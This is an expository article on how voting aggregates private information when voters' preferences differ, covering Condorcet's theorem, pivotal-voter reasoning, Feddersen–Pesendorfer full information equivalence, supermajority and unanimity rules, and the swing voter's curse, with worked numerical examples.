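# Information aggregation by voting when voters have different preferences and incomplete information

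## The question, the basic model and the terms

Information aggregation by voting is the pooling, through an election, of evidence that many voters hold separately. Voters choosing between two policies may together have ample evidence about which one will work, even if each of them has little. Elections also settle disagreements about what people want, and Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1999), in *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting*, treat these as two distinct roles. Many elections have to do both. In a referendum on a trade agreement, for example, voters want different things from the agreement, and few of them know which industries it would help. The question is when such an election picks the alternative that a majority would choose if every voter knew the facts, and what prevents this in other cases.

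The mathematical study of the subject began in 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majorities of fallible judges. The field took its present form in the 1990s, when economists and political scientists began to treat voters as players in a game, each of whom considers what the others may know. The best-known positive result is Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theorem in *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information* (1997), which states that, under their conditions, the winner of a large election would not change if all private information became common knowledge.

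### The model

An electorate chooses between two alternatives, A and B. What some or all voters want depends on an unknown fact, the state, which is either α or β. All voters start with the same probability for α, the prior, which is one half in the examples below. Each voter then receives a signal, a private and imperfect piece of evidence about the state, such as an article she has read, a conversation with someone in the trade or a hunch. In the simplest case a signal points either to A or to B, and given the state, each voter's signal is independent of the others'. Everyone votes at the same time, and the alternative with more votes wins. The number of voters is odd, so there cannot be a tie.

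A strategy assigns a vote to each signal a voter might receive. A voter is responsive if her vote changes with her signal. A set of strategies, one for each voter, is a Nash equilibrium if no voter could do better by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. Equilibria are the theory's predictions of how people will vote.

Voters also differ in how much evidence they need. In *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, Heese and Lauermann (2019) describe a voter's preferences by a single number y, her threshold of doubt. Alternative A is worth 1 − y to her in state α and −y in state β, while B is worth 0 in both. If she gives α probability p, her expected value from A is p(1 − y) − (1 − p)y = p − y, so she prefers A exactly when p exceeds y. For example, a voter with y = 0.3 prefers A if she thinks α is more than 30% likely, while a voter with y = 0.8 prefers A only if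 she thinks α is more than 80% likely.

### Three ways to disagree

Some voters are partisans, who prefer the same alternative in every state. In the notation just given, a partisan of A has a threshold of 0 and a partisan of B a threshold of 1, and no evidence moves either of them. All other voters are independents: their preferred alternative depends on the state. (The word has nothing to do with the statistical independence of signals.)

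Two independents may both want A in α and B in β and still vote differently, because their thresholds differ. If both think α has probability 0.6, the one with threshold 0.5 votes for A and the one with threshold 0.8 votes for B. Jurors disagree in this way when they all want to convict the guilty but differ over how much doubt is reasonable. These disagreements disappear once everyone knows the state.

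Other independents want opposite things in the same state, so learning the facts increases their disagreement. Bhattacharya (2007), in *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections*, gives the example of an isolated country that votes on joining the World Trade Organization without knowing whether its comparative advantage lies in industry or in farming. If it lies in industry, industrial workers want to join and farmers do not. If it lies in farming, their preferences are reversed. The same news about the country's factories should therefore push the two groups in opposite directions.

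The informed majority choice is the alternative that would win if everybody knew the state. By convention it is A in α and B in β. Independents who want the informed majority choice in each state are aligned, and those who want the opposite are misaligned. For example, an electorate of 100 might have 20 partisans of A, 25 partisans of B, 40 aligned independents and 15 misaligned ones. If everybody knew the state, A would get 20 + 40 = 60 votes in α and 20 + 15 = 35 in β. The result depends on the state only because the aligned outnumber the misaligned by 25, which is more than B's lead of 5 among partisans.

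### Condorcet's theorem

In Condorcet's model, voters have no conflicting preferences. One alternative is correct, and each of n voters independently picks it with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. The probability that a majority is correct then rises with n (for odd n) and tends to one. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes approaches p, which exceeds one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sketches this proof.

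Suppose p = 0.6, so a single voter is right 60 per cent of the time. Among three voters, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 11 voters the figure is 75 per cent, with 101 about 98 per cent, and with 1,001 the chance of a wrong majority is below one in a billion.

That last number is hard to believe of any real electorate because it assumes that voters' errors are independent. Suppose a misleading report reaches everybody in one election out of ten and pulls each voter's chance of being right below one half. The majority in a large electorate is then wrong in about one election out of ten, however many people vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects the claim that huge groups are nearly infallible for this kind of reason, but keeps the milder claim that larger groups do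 better than smaller ones. Models with signals that are independent given the state have the same weakness, so their limiting probabilities of one are best read as results about private errors cancelling out.

Majority voting can still aggregate information when voters' interests conflict. Miller (1996), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, reviews variants of the theorem, including one for this case. Suppose a fraction m of the voters would gain from A and the rest from B, and each voter recognises her own interest, and votes for it, with probability p. A's expected share of the vote is mp + (1 − m)(1 − p), which exceeds one half by (2m − 1)(2p − 1)/2. If m and p are both 0.6, A's expected share is 52 per cent, which makes A very likely to win if the electorate is large enough. As long as p is above one half, errors shrink the majority's expected lead without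 reversing it.

### Voting as if the others had tied

These calculations all assume sincere voting, meaning that each voter backs the alternative that looks better on her own information without considering when her vote would matter. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that sincere voting by all is in general not a Nash equilibrium, even when voters have a common preference.

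For example, eleven voters all want A in α and B in β, and each has a threshold of one half. A signal for A comes with probability 0.9 in α and 0.4 in β, the probabilities that Deng, Tao and Wang (2024) use for residents voting on a housing tax in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*. Judging by her own signal alone, a voter with a signal for A gives α a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69 per cent, and one with a signal for B gives it 14 per cent. Sincere voters therefore follow their signals. In a large electorate, A would then get about 90 per cent of the vote in α and 40 per cent in β, so it would win in α and lose in β, as the voters want.

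If ten of the eleven voters follow their signals, the remaining voter's vote changes the outcome only when the ten split five–five. A vote is called pivotal when it changes the outcome because the other votes are tied or one short of a tie. The probability of a five–five split is 252 × (0.9 × 0.1)⁵ in α, about 0.0015, and 252 × (0.4 × 0.6)⁵ in β, about 0.20. The split is therefore (0.24/0.09)⁵, or about 135, times as likely in β as in α.

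So if she supposes that her vote is pivotal, she should give α a probability of only 1 in 136. This probability, before she uses her own signal, is her induced belief. A signal for A multiplies the odds on α by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, which still leaves them at 60 to 1 against, so she should vote for B whatever her signal. This holds even if a tie is unlikely, because her vote has no effect in any other case. The same reasoning applies to each of the eleven voters, so sincere voting by all of them is not an equilibrium.

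That calculation supposed that the other ten were following their signals, so it does not show that everyone should ignore hers. Whether sincere voting is rational depends on how well the voting rule fits the signals. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1999 survey gives the example of a three-member jury whose signals are right with probability 0.8 in both states. Under majority rule a juror is pivotal when the other two disagree, which is equally likely whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so she does best to follow her own signal. Under unanimity she is pivotal only when both others vote to convict. If they vote sincerely, a juror with an innocent signal must suppose that two of the three signals indicate guilt, which makes guilt 80 per cent likely. With a threshold of 0.7, she votes to convict despite her own signal. The rationality of sincere voting also depends on who else votes. Acharya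 and Meirowitz (2017), in *Sincere voting in large elections*, reversed the Austen-Smith and Banks finding by adding voters who receive no information in favour of either alternative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives several reasons to doubt that people use pivotal reasoning. Voters may be unable or unwilling to make the inference, and discussion before the vote may make it unnecessary. The most serious doubt is about motive. In a large election the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight wish to express one's honest opinion outweighs the incentive to vote strategically. Pivotal reasoning is therefore most plausible in committees, and how far voters in large elections use it is an empirical question.

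### Common interests, and why they are special

Even when sincere voting is not an equilibrium, voters with the same interests can do well in equilibrium, because the best strategy they could share is itself an equilibrium. Andrew McLennan proved this in 1998 in the *American Political Science Review*. Let s be the shared strategy with the highest common payoff, and suppose that one voter could gain by switching to another strategy t. Everyone would then gain, because their interests are the same. Now let each voter independently use t with a small probability ε and s otherwise. The cases in which exactly one voter switches raise the common payoff by an amount proportional to ε, while the cases with two or more switchers have a probability of order ε², which is negligible for small ε. The mixture therefore gives a higher payoff than s, which contradicts the choice of s as the best shared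 strategy, so no voter can gain by departing from s.

In the eleven-voter example, the best shared strategy is to vote for B on a signal for B, and to vote for A about 83 per cent of the time on a signal for A. A voter with a signal for A is then indifferent between the two alternatives. The majority is right 96 per cent of the time in α and 88 per cent in β, or 92 per cent overall. Sincere voting would do worse overall, at 88 per cent. It would be right nearly 100 per cent of the time in α but only 75 per cent in β, where each voter has just a 0.6 chance of a correct signal. Bhattacharya notes more generally that wherever sincere voting would aggregate information, some equilibrium does so too.

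McLennan's result guarantees that a good equilibrium exists but does not exclude bad ones. If all eleven voters always vote for B, no single vote can change the outcome, so nobody gains by deviating, and B wins in both states. More importantly, the proof fails when voters' interests differ, because it requires that a change that benefits one voter benefits everyone. A voter whose interests conflict with the majority's may gain by departing from the strategy that serves the majority, because the alternative an informed majority would choose then loses more often. Without a common payoff to maximise, showing that a good equilibrium exists requires another argument, and Bhattacharya finds that directly opposed interests can produce equilibria in which the wrong alternative wins.

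### Full information equivalence

Full information equivalence means that, as the electorate grows, the winner is almost surely the one that would win if all voters knew the state. Under the convention adopted here, this requires that, along a sequence of equilibria in ever larger electorates, the probability of A winning in α and the probability of B winning in β both tend to one. The property concerns the limit, so it guarantees nothing for a committee of eleven. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1997 wording refers to pooled private information instead of the state. The two versions are equivalent when signals are informative and independent, because a very large number of such signals identifies the state.

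An election can have the property even when voters' information plays no part in the result. If 55 per cent of voters are partisans of B, B wins in both states, as it would if everyone were fully informed. Heese and Lauermann therefore assume that neither side's partisans make up a majority in expectation.

Full information equivalence also depends only on how many voters prefer each alternative, not on how much each voter gains or loses. Suppose that in state α sixty voters each gain 1 from A and forty each lose 3. The informed majority choice is A, so an election that chooses A meets the standard but leaves the hundred voters worse off by 60 in total. Someone who cares about total welfare might prefer an election that fails to aggregate information.

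Proofs, experiments, voting records and surveys provide different kinds of evidence on the question. A proof shows what follows from assumptions about preferences, signals and rationality, including that some outcomes are impossible, but it cannot show that actual voters fit those assumptions. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the state, the signals and the payoffs, so she knows the informed majority choice and can check whether subjects reason about pivotal votes. However, the groups are small and the subjects' preferences are induced by payments. Records of real votes involve real stakes and conflict, but the researcher does not see the signals and often never learns the state. Surveys let researchers estimate how choices would shift if people knew more, usually by comparing well-informed respondents with similar but less informed ones. These estimates are reliable only if the comparison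 is sound.

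## Why large elections can succeed when voters need different amounts of evidence

McLennan's theorem applies to voters who share one payoff. Aligned independents with different thresholds do not, because at some beliefs a change that makes A more likely to win helps one of them and hurts another. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1997 theorem shows that large elections can still aggregate information. It is stronger than McLennan's in one respect, because McLennan's guarantees only that some good equilibrium exists. Under the 1997 theorem, every sequence of equilibria leads to the informed outcome, provided that voters with the same preferences and the same signal vote alike and that partisans vote for the alternative they prefer.

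### The 1997 model

In this model the state is a number between 0 and 1 instead of one of two possibilities. Bhattacharya's example is a jury judging a defendant's degree of guilt. Every juror wants to acquit at low degrees and convict at high ones, but jurors differ over how guilty the defendant must be to be convicted.

Each voter has a leaning towards A. Leanings are independent of one another and of the state, and everyone knows their distribution but not anyone else's leaning. A voter's gain from having A instead of B rises continuously with her leaning and with the state. The most important assumption is that a higher state makes A more attractive to every voter, including partisans, who prefer the same alternative in every state. If voters knew the state, a majority would want B at state 0 and A at state 1, so they would split evenly at some dividing state in between. States above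 it correspond to α, and states below it to β.

Voters receive signals that are independent given the state. Higher states make signals for A relatively more likely, and no signal is conclusive.

In equilibrium, voters follow cut-off strategies. Conditional on being pivotal, voters with the same signal have the same beliefs about the state, so A's expected advantage differs among them only through their leanings. Those with leanings above some cut-off vote for A, and those below it vote for B. A signal for A lowers the cut-off. Voters whose leanings lie above all the cut-offs always vote for A, those below all of them always vote for B, and only those in between respond to their signals.

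Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that the share of responsive voters goes to zero as the electorate grows, but full information equivalence still holds. They also showed that if A needs x per cent of the vote to win, A's share in a large electorate is very close to x per cent with probability close to one.

The two-state version used by Heese and Lauermann and by Bhattacharya makes it easier to see how all three can hold at once.

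### A worked example

Suppose that 30 per cent of voters are partisans of A and 10 per cent are partisans of B. The other 60 per cent are aligned independents whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The two states, α and β, are equally likely, and each signal is right with probability 0.6. If voters knew the state, A would get 90 per cent of the vote in α and 30 per cent in β, so the informed majority choice is A in α and B in β.

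If every voter gave α the same probability p, A would get a share of 0.3 + 0.6p. Under sincere voting, p is 0.6 for a voter with a signal for A and 0.4 for a voter with a signal for B, so 66 per cent of the first group and 54 per cent of the second vote for A. In α, where 60 per cent of signals favour A, A's share is 0.6 × 66 + 0.4 × 54 = 61.2 per cent. In β it is 58.8 per cent, so A wins in both states, however many people vote.

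Now let voters suppose that their votes are pivotal. With 2n + 1 voters, a vote is pivotal when the other 2n split evenly. If A's expected share is q, this happens with probability

C(2n, n) × [q(1 − q)]ⁿ,

where C(2n, n) counts the ways to choose n voters out of 2n. The product q(1 − q) is largest at q = ½, so a tie is likelier in the state where the expected vote is closer to even. Under sincere voting that state is β, because 58.8 is closer to 50 than 61.2 is. The difference is slight for each pair of voters but compounds: with 1,001 voters a tie is about 22,000 times as likely in β as in α. Someone who supposed that her vote was pivotal would be nearly certain of β, and would vote for B unless she was a partisan of A or had a threshold close to zero.

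But if everyone reasoned that way, A's share would fall to about 30 per cent, and a tie would indicate something different. We can find an equilibrium by starting with a possible induced belief, working out how people would vote if they held it, and checking what a tie would then indicate. The table shows the results for 1,001 voters.

| Induced belief that voters start from | A's expected share in α | A's expected share in β | A tie is likelier in | Belief that a tie would justify |
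|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 36.8% | 35.9% | α, by 187 to 1 | 0.995 |
| 0.20 | 43.2% | 41.7% | α, by 122 to 1 | 0.992 |
| 0.34 | 51.8% | 49.7% | β, by 1.9 to 1 | 0.34 |
| 0.40 | 55.4% | 53.1% | β, by 51 to 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 61.2% | 58.8% | β, by 22,000 to 1 | 0.00005 |

Only at 0.34 does the belief that voters start from agree with the one that a tie would justify. When voters start with too much confidence in α, A is ahead in both states, β is the closer contest, and a tie points to β. When they start with too little, A is behind in both, α is the closer contest, and a tie points to α. (The word "adjusts" suggests a process, but the model has none. Everyone votes once, and the equilibrium belief is simply the one that is consistent with the voting it produces.)

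### The equal-margins condition

As the electorate grows, the induced belief in this example approaches about 0.33. At that belief, a voter with a signal for A gives α a probability of 0.42, and a voter with a signal for B gives it 0.24. The responsive voters are therefore the independents with thresholds between these two values, who make up 10.6 per cent of the electorate. A gets 51.1 per cent of the vote in α and 48.9 per cent in β, so the right alternative wins in each state.

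The shares are equally far from one half, both in the example and beyond it. The proof, in the form Heese and Lauermann give, has three steps.

1. The induced belief cannot tend to 0. If it did, nearly everyone except A's partisans would vote for B, and A would get about 30 per cent in both states. But A always does a little better in α, because signals for A are commoner there. So α would be the closer contest and a tie would point to α, which contradicts a belief near 0. By the same reasoning the belief cannot tend to 1, where A would get about 90 per cent and a tie would point to β.
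2. The two expected margins must therefore become equal. If one state stayed closer to even than the other by a fixed amount, the ratio of the two tie probabilities would grow exponentially with n. A tie would then reveal the state almost perfectly, and the belief would go to 0 or 1 after all.
3. Equal distances from one half leave two possibilities. Either the two expected shares coincide or they lie on opposite sides. They cannot coincide, because at any belief strictly between 0 and 1 some voters are responsive, and their signals favour A more often in α. So A is above one half in α and below it in β, and the law of large numbers does the rest.

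There is only one such belief, because A's share in both states rises with the induced belief. All equilibria of a large electorate therefore look alike. If A's partisans were 40 per cent of voters instead of 30, with correspondingly fewer independents, the same condition would lower the induced belief to 0.19, and A would get 50.6 per cent in α and 49.4 per cent in β. Independents would offset the extra partisans by requiring more evidence before voting for A, but the margins would shrink.

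The vote also doesn't have to be close. With the original partisans and signals that are right 90 per cent of the time, A would get about 65 per cent of the vote in α and 35 per cent in β.

These are limits, and results in smaller electorates can fall well short of them. With 1,001 voters, A's expected share is 51.8 per cent in α and 49.7 per cent in β, as in the table, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. A therefore wins in α about 88 per cent of the time, but B wins in β only about 58 per cent of the time. With 10,001 voters, these probabilities rise to 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. With 100,001, the expected shares are within about a hundredth of a point of the limits, and the chance of a wrong winner is negligible. The theorem is therefore of little use for a parish council or a shareholders' meeting with a few hundred votes, at least when signals are as weak as these.

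### Why responsive voters become rare when there are many states

In the example, about a tenth of the voters stay responsive however large the electorate becomes, whereas in the 1997 model the responsive share shrinks to zero. The difference comes from how much voters can learn from a tie.

With two states, A's expected vote shares are equally far from one half, one above and one below, and a tie is roughly as likely in one state as in the other. A voter who supposes that her vote is pivotal therefore remains uncertain about the state, so her signal still matters. If there were a continuum of states and a tenth of the electorate still voted according to their signals, A's expected share would rise steadily with the state and equal one half at a single state. In a very large electorate, a tie would then imply that the state is almost exactly that one, and a pivotal voter would learn almost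 nothing from her own signal. Hardly any votes would depend on signals, which contradicts the assumption that a tenth do.

The state that a tie indicates must be the dividing state, where an informed electorate would split evenly. Voters who are nearly sure of the state vote much as an informed electorate would. If a tie indicated a state well above the dividing one, a clear majority would therefore vote for A whatever the signals were. Ties would then be most likely in the lowest states, which is a contradiction. If a tie indicates the dividing state, there is no such contradiction. A's share is then close to one half in every state, slightly above it when the state is above the dividing one and slightly below it when the state is below.

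The outcome is still right because the number of responsive voters grows even as their share falls. We can roughly calculate how fast this happens if we assume that the signal probabilities vary smoothly with the state. Let r be the responsive share among N voters.

- A's expected share changes with the state at a rate proportional to r, and chance moves the actual share by about 1/√N. A tie therefore locates the state to within a distance δ of about 1/(r√N).
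- When the remaining uncertainty is of size δ, a signal shifts the expected state by an amount proportional to δ². The responsive voters are those whose decision this shift can change, so r is proportional to δ².
- Putting the two together, r is proportional to 1/(r²N), so r shrinks like N^(−1/3).

An electorate 1,000 times as large thus has a responsive share one tenth the size, but 100 times as many responsive voters. The right alternative's expected lead in votes grows like N^(2/3), while chance variation grows only like N^(1/2). The lead eventually outweighs chance variation, but slowly, since multiplying the electorate by 1,000 only about triples the ratio between them.

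### Supermajority rules

The 1999 survey *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* points out that if sincere voters would give A a larger share of the vote in α than in β, a large electorate decides correctly only when the share A needs to win lies between the two. In the example, that means a rule between 58.8 and 61.2 per cent. Sincere voters choose A in both states under simple majority, and B in both states under a two-thirds rule.

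Strategic voters do not need such luck. Suppose A needs a share θ of the votes. A vote is then pivotal when A has almost exactly that share of the others' votes, and Bhattacharya shows that in the limit the quantity

q^θ × (1 − q)^(1−θ)

must be the same in both states. At θ = ½ this reduces to the equal-margins condition. The expression has a single peak, at q = θ, so the two expected shares must lie on opposite sides of θ whenever they differ.

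Under a two-thirds rule, the example gives an induced belief of 0.62, and A's expected share is 67.8 per cent in α and 65.5 per cent in β, so A passes in α and fails in β. With the same information, the same voters choose A much more often than under simple majority, because a vote matters only when two thirds of the others are for A, which is stronger evidence for A. In this model, therefore, requiring two thirds for a constitutional amendment does not make it harder for a good amendment to pass, so long as an informed electorate would give it two thirds. This conclusion follows from the assumption that voters fully offset the rule, and it is hard to accept as a description of real amendments.

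When the rule is so strict that A would fail even if voters were informed, the belief does go to an extreme. With a 95 per cent rule, the vote is always closer in α, so voters who suppose they are pivotal become almost certain that the state is α. A gets about 90 per cent and fails in both states, as it would if everyone knew the state. This fits Bhattacharya's theorem, under which full information equivalence holds for any required share strictly between 0 and 1 when all independents are aligned.

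### Unanimity

Requiring every vote is different. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, examined juries in which everyone wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and found that unanimity can make both errors common. (An electorate with partisans of B is a dull case, since A never wins under unanimity, informed or not.)

Consider the jury from the previous section, with signals that are right with probability 0.8 and a threshold of 0.7, but with twelve members. If they all voted sincerely, the jury would convict an innocent defendant about four times in a billion, and a guilty one only 7 per cent of the time. As in the jury of three, however, a juror with an innocent signal would then do better to vote to convict. In equilibrium jurors with guilty signals always vote to convict, and those with innocent signals do so with some probability σ that leaves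 them indifferent. Let g and h be the probabilities that a juror votes to convict a guilty and an innocent defendant:

g = 0.8 + 0.2σ and h = 0.2 + 0.8σ.

A juror with an innocent signal is indifferent when the odds of guilt, supposing that the other eleven vote to convict, equal the odds at her threshold:

(g/h)¹¹ × (0.2/0.8) = 0.7/0.3.

This gives σ = 0.71. The jury then convicts 4.3 per cent of innocent defendants and acquits 51 per cent of guilty ones. If seven votes were enough to convict, sincere voting would be an equilibrium, and the two error rates would be 0.4 and 1.9 per cent.

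Under unanimity, a larger jury does not help. As the jury grows, σ tends to 1 at a rate that keeps the expected number of votes to acquit finite, at about 3 for an innocent defendant and 0.74 for a guilty one. Since one such vote is enough to acquit, the jury convicts an innocent defendant with probability e^(−2.98), or 5 per cent, and a guilty one with probability e^(−0.74), or 47 per cent. Under a 99 per cent rule, by contrast, the number of votes needed to acquit grows with the jury, so the law of large numbers can separate the two states.

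The 1999 survey also considers twelve jurors who each vote to convict only if they think guilt is at least 90 per cent likely. The probability of convicting an innocent defendant is highest when conviction takes three votes, and zero when it takes one. Under the one-vote rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if nobody else votes to convict. If the others always vote to acquit, she learns nothing from this. A guilty signal then makes guilt only 80 per cent likely, so she votes to acquit too.

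In the 1998 model, any jury that is not unanimous for conviction acquits. In many courts it would be a hung jury, followed by a new trial. Coughlan, in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), showed that sincere voting can be an equilibrium when hung juries lead to new trials, and that when jurors do vote sincerely, unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. Sincere voting can be an equilibrium because a juror is now also pivotal when all the others vote to acquit, so being pivotal no longer implies that the evidence is against the defendant. According to the 1999 survey, however, repeated trials use jurors inefficiently, because one jury as large as the expected total across the trials, deciding by simple majority, would make fewer errors of both kinds.

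### What the result depends on

The result assumes that voters know how preferences are distributed, and in the example they must know it precisely. Suppose everybody believes that partisans are split 30 to 10 and votes accordingly, but 2 per cent of the electorate are partisans of A whom everybody mistook for partisans of B. A's share is then two points higher, at 53.1 per cent in α and 50.9 per cent in β, so A wins in both states. Independents do not offset the mistake, because nobody knows of it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that full information equivalence also generally fails when voters know they are uncertain about the distribution.

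Shared errors in the signals are less damaging than a mistake of that size about partisans. In the limiting equilibrium, A's share passes one half exactly when half the signals favour A, so a misleading report would change the winner only if it cut the proportion of correct signals from 60 per cent to below 50. The margin of votes is narrow, but a shared error moves few votes because only a tenth of the electorate responds to signals.

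The remaining assumption is that voters reason as if the election were tied, but not all of them have to. If half the independents in the example voted sincerely, the others could compensate by leaning further towards B. Their induced belief would fall to about 0.16, and the right alternative would still win. If more than about 69 per cent were sincere, A would win in β even if every strategic independent voted for B. Heese and Lauermann describe another example in which information aggregates with 40 per cent sincere voters but would not if nearly all were sincere. The strategic voters must know roughly how many voters are sincere.

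People have the least reason to think this way in the large electorates where doing so would work best. With 1,001 voters, a vote in the example is pivotal about one time in fifty, which is often enough to be worth thinking about, but B wins in β only 58 per cent of the time. With 100,001 voters, the outcome is almost certain to be right, but the chance of being pivotal is below one in a trillion. If voters in large elections behave as the theorem predicts, they must have some habit or rule of thumb that leads to the same votes, such as distrusting an alternative with many committed supporters. There is some evidence of such behaviour in small groups, where a tie is a real possibility. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, found that under unanimity many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own signals, although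 the groups' decisions departed from the theory's predictions.

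## Partisans, uninformed voters and the case for abstaining

In every example so far, everybody votes and has some evidence about the state. Real electorates also include people who know almost nothing about a question on the ballot and are free to skip it. In *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1995, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1996), Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that such people may do better to abstain, even if voting costs them nothing and they think one alternative is probably better. They also showed that a large election still picks the alternative that a majority would choose if everyone were informed, because some uninformed voters offset the partisans' votes and the rest abstain.

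### A vote that can only do harm

In their opening example, A is the status quo and B is a reform, which may be expensive (state α) or cheap (state β). All voters want A if the reform is expensive and B if it is cheap. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do. The others all assign a prior probability of 90 per cent to α.

If everybody voted on the evidence they had, the uninformed would all vote for A. In state α, where A is better, the informed would vote for A too, so no single vote could change the outcome. An uninformed vote could matter only in state β, where B is better and the informed vote for B, so each uninformed voter should vote for B despite being 90 per cent sure that A is better. But if all the uninformed did that, a vote could matter only in α, and each of them would want to switch back to A.

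Uninformed voters can avoid this problem by abstaining. Suppose all the other uninformed voters abstain. One more vote can then affect the result only if there is exactly one informed voter. In that case, a vote for A changes nothing in α, where A wins anyway, but in β it turns a certain win for B into a tie, which a coin toss decides wrongly half the time. It therefore lowers the chance of the right outcome by 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points. A vote for B lowers it by 45 points, and neither vote can raise it.

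This expected loss is called the swing voter's curse, where a swing voter is one whose vote decides the election. Feddersen and Pesendorfer named it after the winner's curse in auctions. When several firms bid for an oil lease and each bids its estimate of the lease's value, the firm with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is probably too high. A sensible bidder considers what winning would imply about the other firms' estimates, just as a sensible voter considers what a tie would imply about the other voters' information.

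### The model with partisans

The full model adds partisans of both alternatives. Each of a large number of draws produces a partisan of A, a partisan of B, an independent or nobody. Everyone knows the probabilities, but nobody knows how many voters there are or how many are of each kind. The independents are all aligned, and each loses the same amount whichever alternative wins wrongly, so their common threshold of doubt is one half. Each voter knows the state with probability q and otherwise has only the prior. Voters can vote for A, vote for B or abstain.

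Because the number of voters is random, any vote has some chance of being pivotal. Partisans therefore always vote for their own side, and informed independents vote for the right alternative. Only the uninformed independents' best choice depends on how others vote.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's first proposition is that an uninformed independent who is indifferent between voting for A and voting for B strictly prefers to abstain. The reason is easiest to see when A and B have equal support apart from the informed independents. An indifferent voter might as well choose by tossing a coin. If the other votes are tied, she is as likely to elect the wrong alternative as the right one, so on average she gains nothing by voting. If one side is one vote ahead, her vote matters only if it goes to the trailing side. Since informed independents all vote for the right alternative, the trailing side is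 more often the wrong one, so on balance her vote does harm.

The random size of the electorate matters here. If she knew that exactly ten other people would vote, a one-vote lead could not occur, and she would lose nothing by voting.

### Offsetting the partisans

In a large electorate, what the uninformed independents do depends on which state makes a tie likelier. Let a be the share of the electorate that votes for A in both states, which consists of A's partisans and any uninformed independents who vote for A. Let b be the corresponding share for B, and let s be the share of informed independents. The expected votes are then

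- a + s for A and b for B in state α,
- a for A and b + s for B in state β.

The abstaining share is the same in both states, so a tie is more likely in the state where the product of the two sides' shares is larger. The products are (a + s)b in α and a(b + s) in β, and the β product is larger by s(a − b). If a exceeds b, a tie is therefore evidence for β, and almost conclusive evidence in a large electorate. Uninformed independents who suppose their votes are pivotal then vote for B, which raises b. If b exceeds a, they vote for A. An equilibrium with some abstention therefore requires a and b to be almost equal. This is the equal-margins condition again, with the right alternative leading by about s in each state.

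Just enough uninformed voters vote for the side with fewer partisans to equalise a and b, and the rest abstain. The first proposition rules out the uninformed voting on both sides, because a group that mixes votes for A with votes for B must be indifferent between the two, and would then rather abstain.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer illustrate this with an electorate of 36 per cent partisans of A, 28 per cent partisans of B and 36 per cent independents. The partisan shares match the proportions of Democrats and Republicans in a 1990 American survey. They assume that 10 per cent of the independents know the state, a figure chosen to give a winning margin of about 5 per cent. Informed independents are therefore 3.6 per cent of the electorate and uninformed ones 32.4 per cent. About a quarter of the uninformed vote for B to offset A's 8-point lead among partisans, and the rest, 24 per cent of the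 electorate, abstain. The table compares this with other things the uninformed might do.

| Uninformed independents | Votes for A and B in α (% of electorate) | Votes for A and B in β (% of electorate) | Winner in α, in β |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vote for B | 39.6 and 60.4 | 36.0 and 64.0 | B, B |
| Half vote for each side | 55.8 and 44.2 | 52.2 and 47.8 | A, A |
| All abstain | 39.6 and 28.0 | 36.0 and 31.6 | A, A |
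| A quarter vote for B, the rest abstain | 39.6 and 36.0 | 36.0 and 39.6 | A, B |

In the last row, the winner gets 52.4 per cent of the votes cast and the loser 47.6, a margin of 4.8 points. The top row shows what would happen if voters thought β slightly more likely than α and the uninformed followed that prior. B would get 60.4 per cent of the vote even in α, and almost half of all elections would elect the wrong candidate. Abstention alone would not fix this, because if all the uninformed stayed out, A's partisans would carry the election in both states. The right candidate wins because 8 per cent of the electorate vote for B with no evidence in its favour.

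If the uninformed are too few to close the gap between the two groups of partisans, they all vote for the side with fewer partisans. Suppose 45 per cent of voters are partisans of A, 25 per cent are partisans of B and 30 per cent are independents, half of them informed. The uninformed 15 per cent cannot close the 20-point gap, so they all vote for B. A then wins in α by 60 to 40, and B wins in β by 55 to 45. If the partisan gap exceeds the whole independent share, the larger group of partisans wins in both states, as it would in a fully informed electorate. A large electorate therefore almost surely chooses the outcome that a fully informed one would, except when the independent share exactly equals the partisan gap. In that case, a fully informed electorate would split evenly in one state.

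The prior does not affect any of these limiting shares, but it matters in smaller electorates. With 1,000 voters, the 36–28–36 proportions and a prior of one half, the right alternative wins about nine times in ten. If the prior for α is 90 per cent, a tie is not strong enough evidence to overcome it fully, so only about 18 per cent of the uninformed vote for B instead of 25 per cent, and B wins in β about 69 per cent of the time. With 100,000 voters, even this prior makes almost no difference.

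In the model, turnout can also rise while the chance of casting a decisive vote falls. The abstaining share is the share of uninformed independents minus the partisan gap, whatever the size of the electorate. If 20 per cent of independents were informed instead of 10, abstention would fall from 24 to 21 per cent and the winning margin would rise from 4.8 to 9.1 per cent, making each vote less likely to be decisive. Theories in which people weigh the cost of voting against its effect on the result imply that turnout should fall in that case. They have particular trouble explaining why voters who are already in the booth skip some of the items on the ballot.

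### An error in the proof

The coin-toss argument above assumed that the two sides had equal support apart from the informed voters. When one side has more partisans, part of the argument can fail. In the 36–28 example, if all the uninformed abstained, A would lead B by 36 to 31.6 in β. If one side were a single vote behind in β, it would more often be B, the right choice, so a coin-toss vote would do some good in that state.

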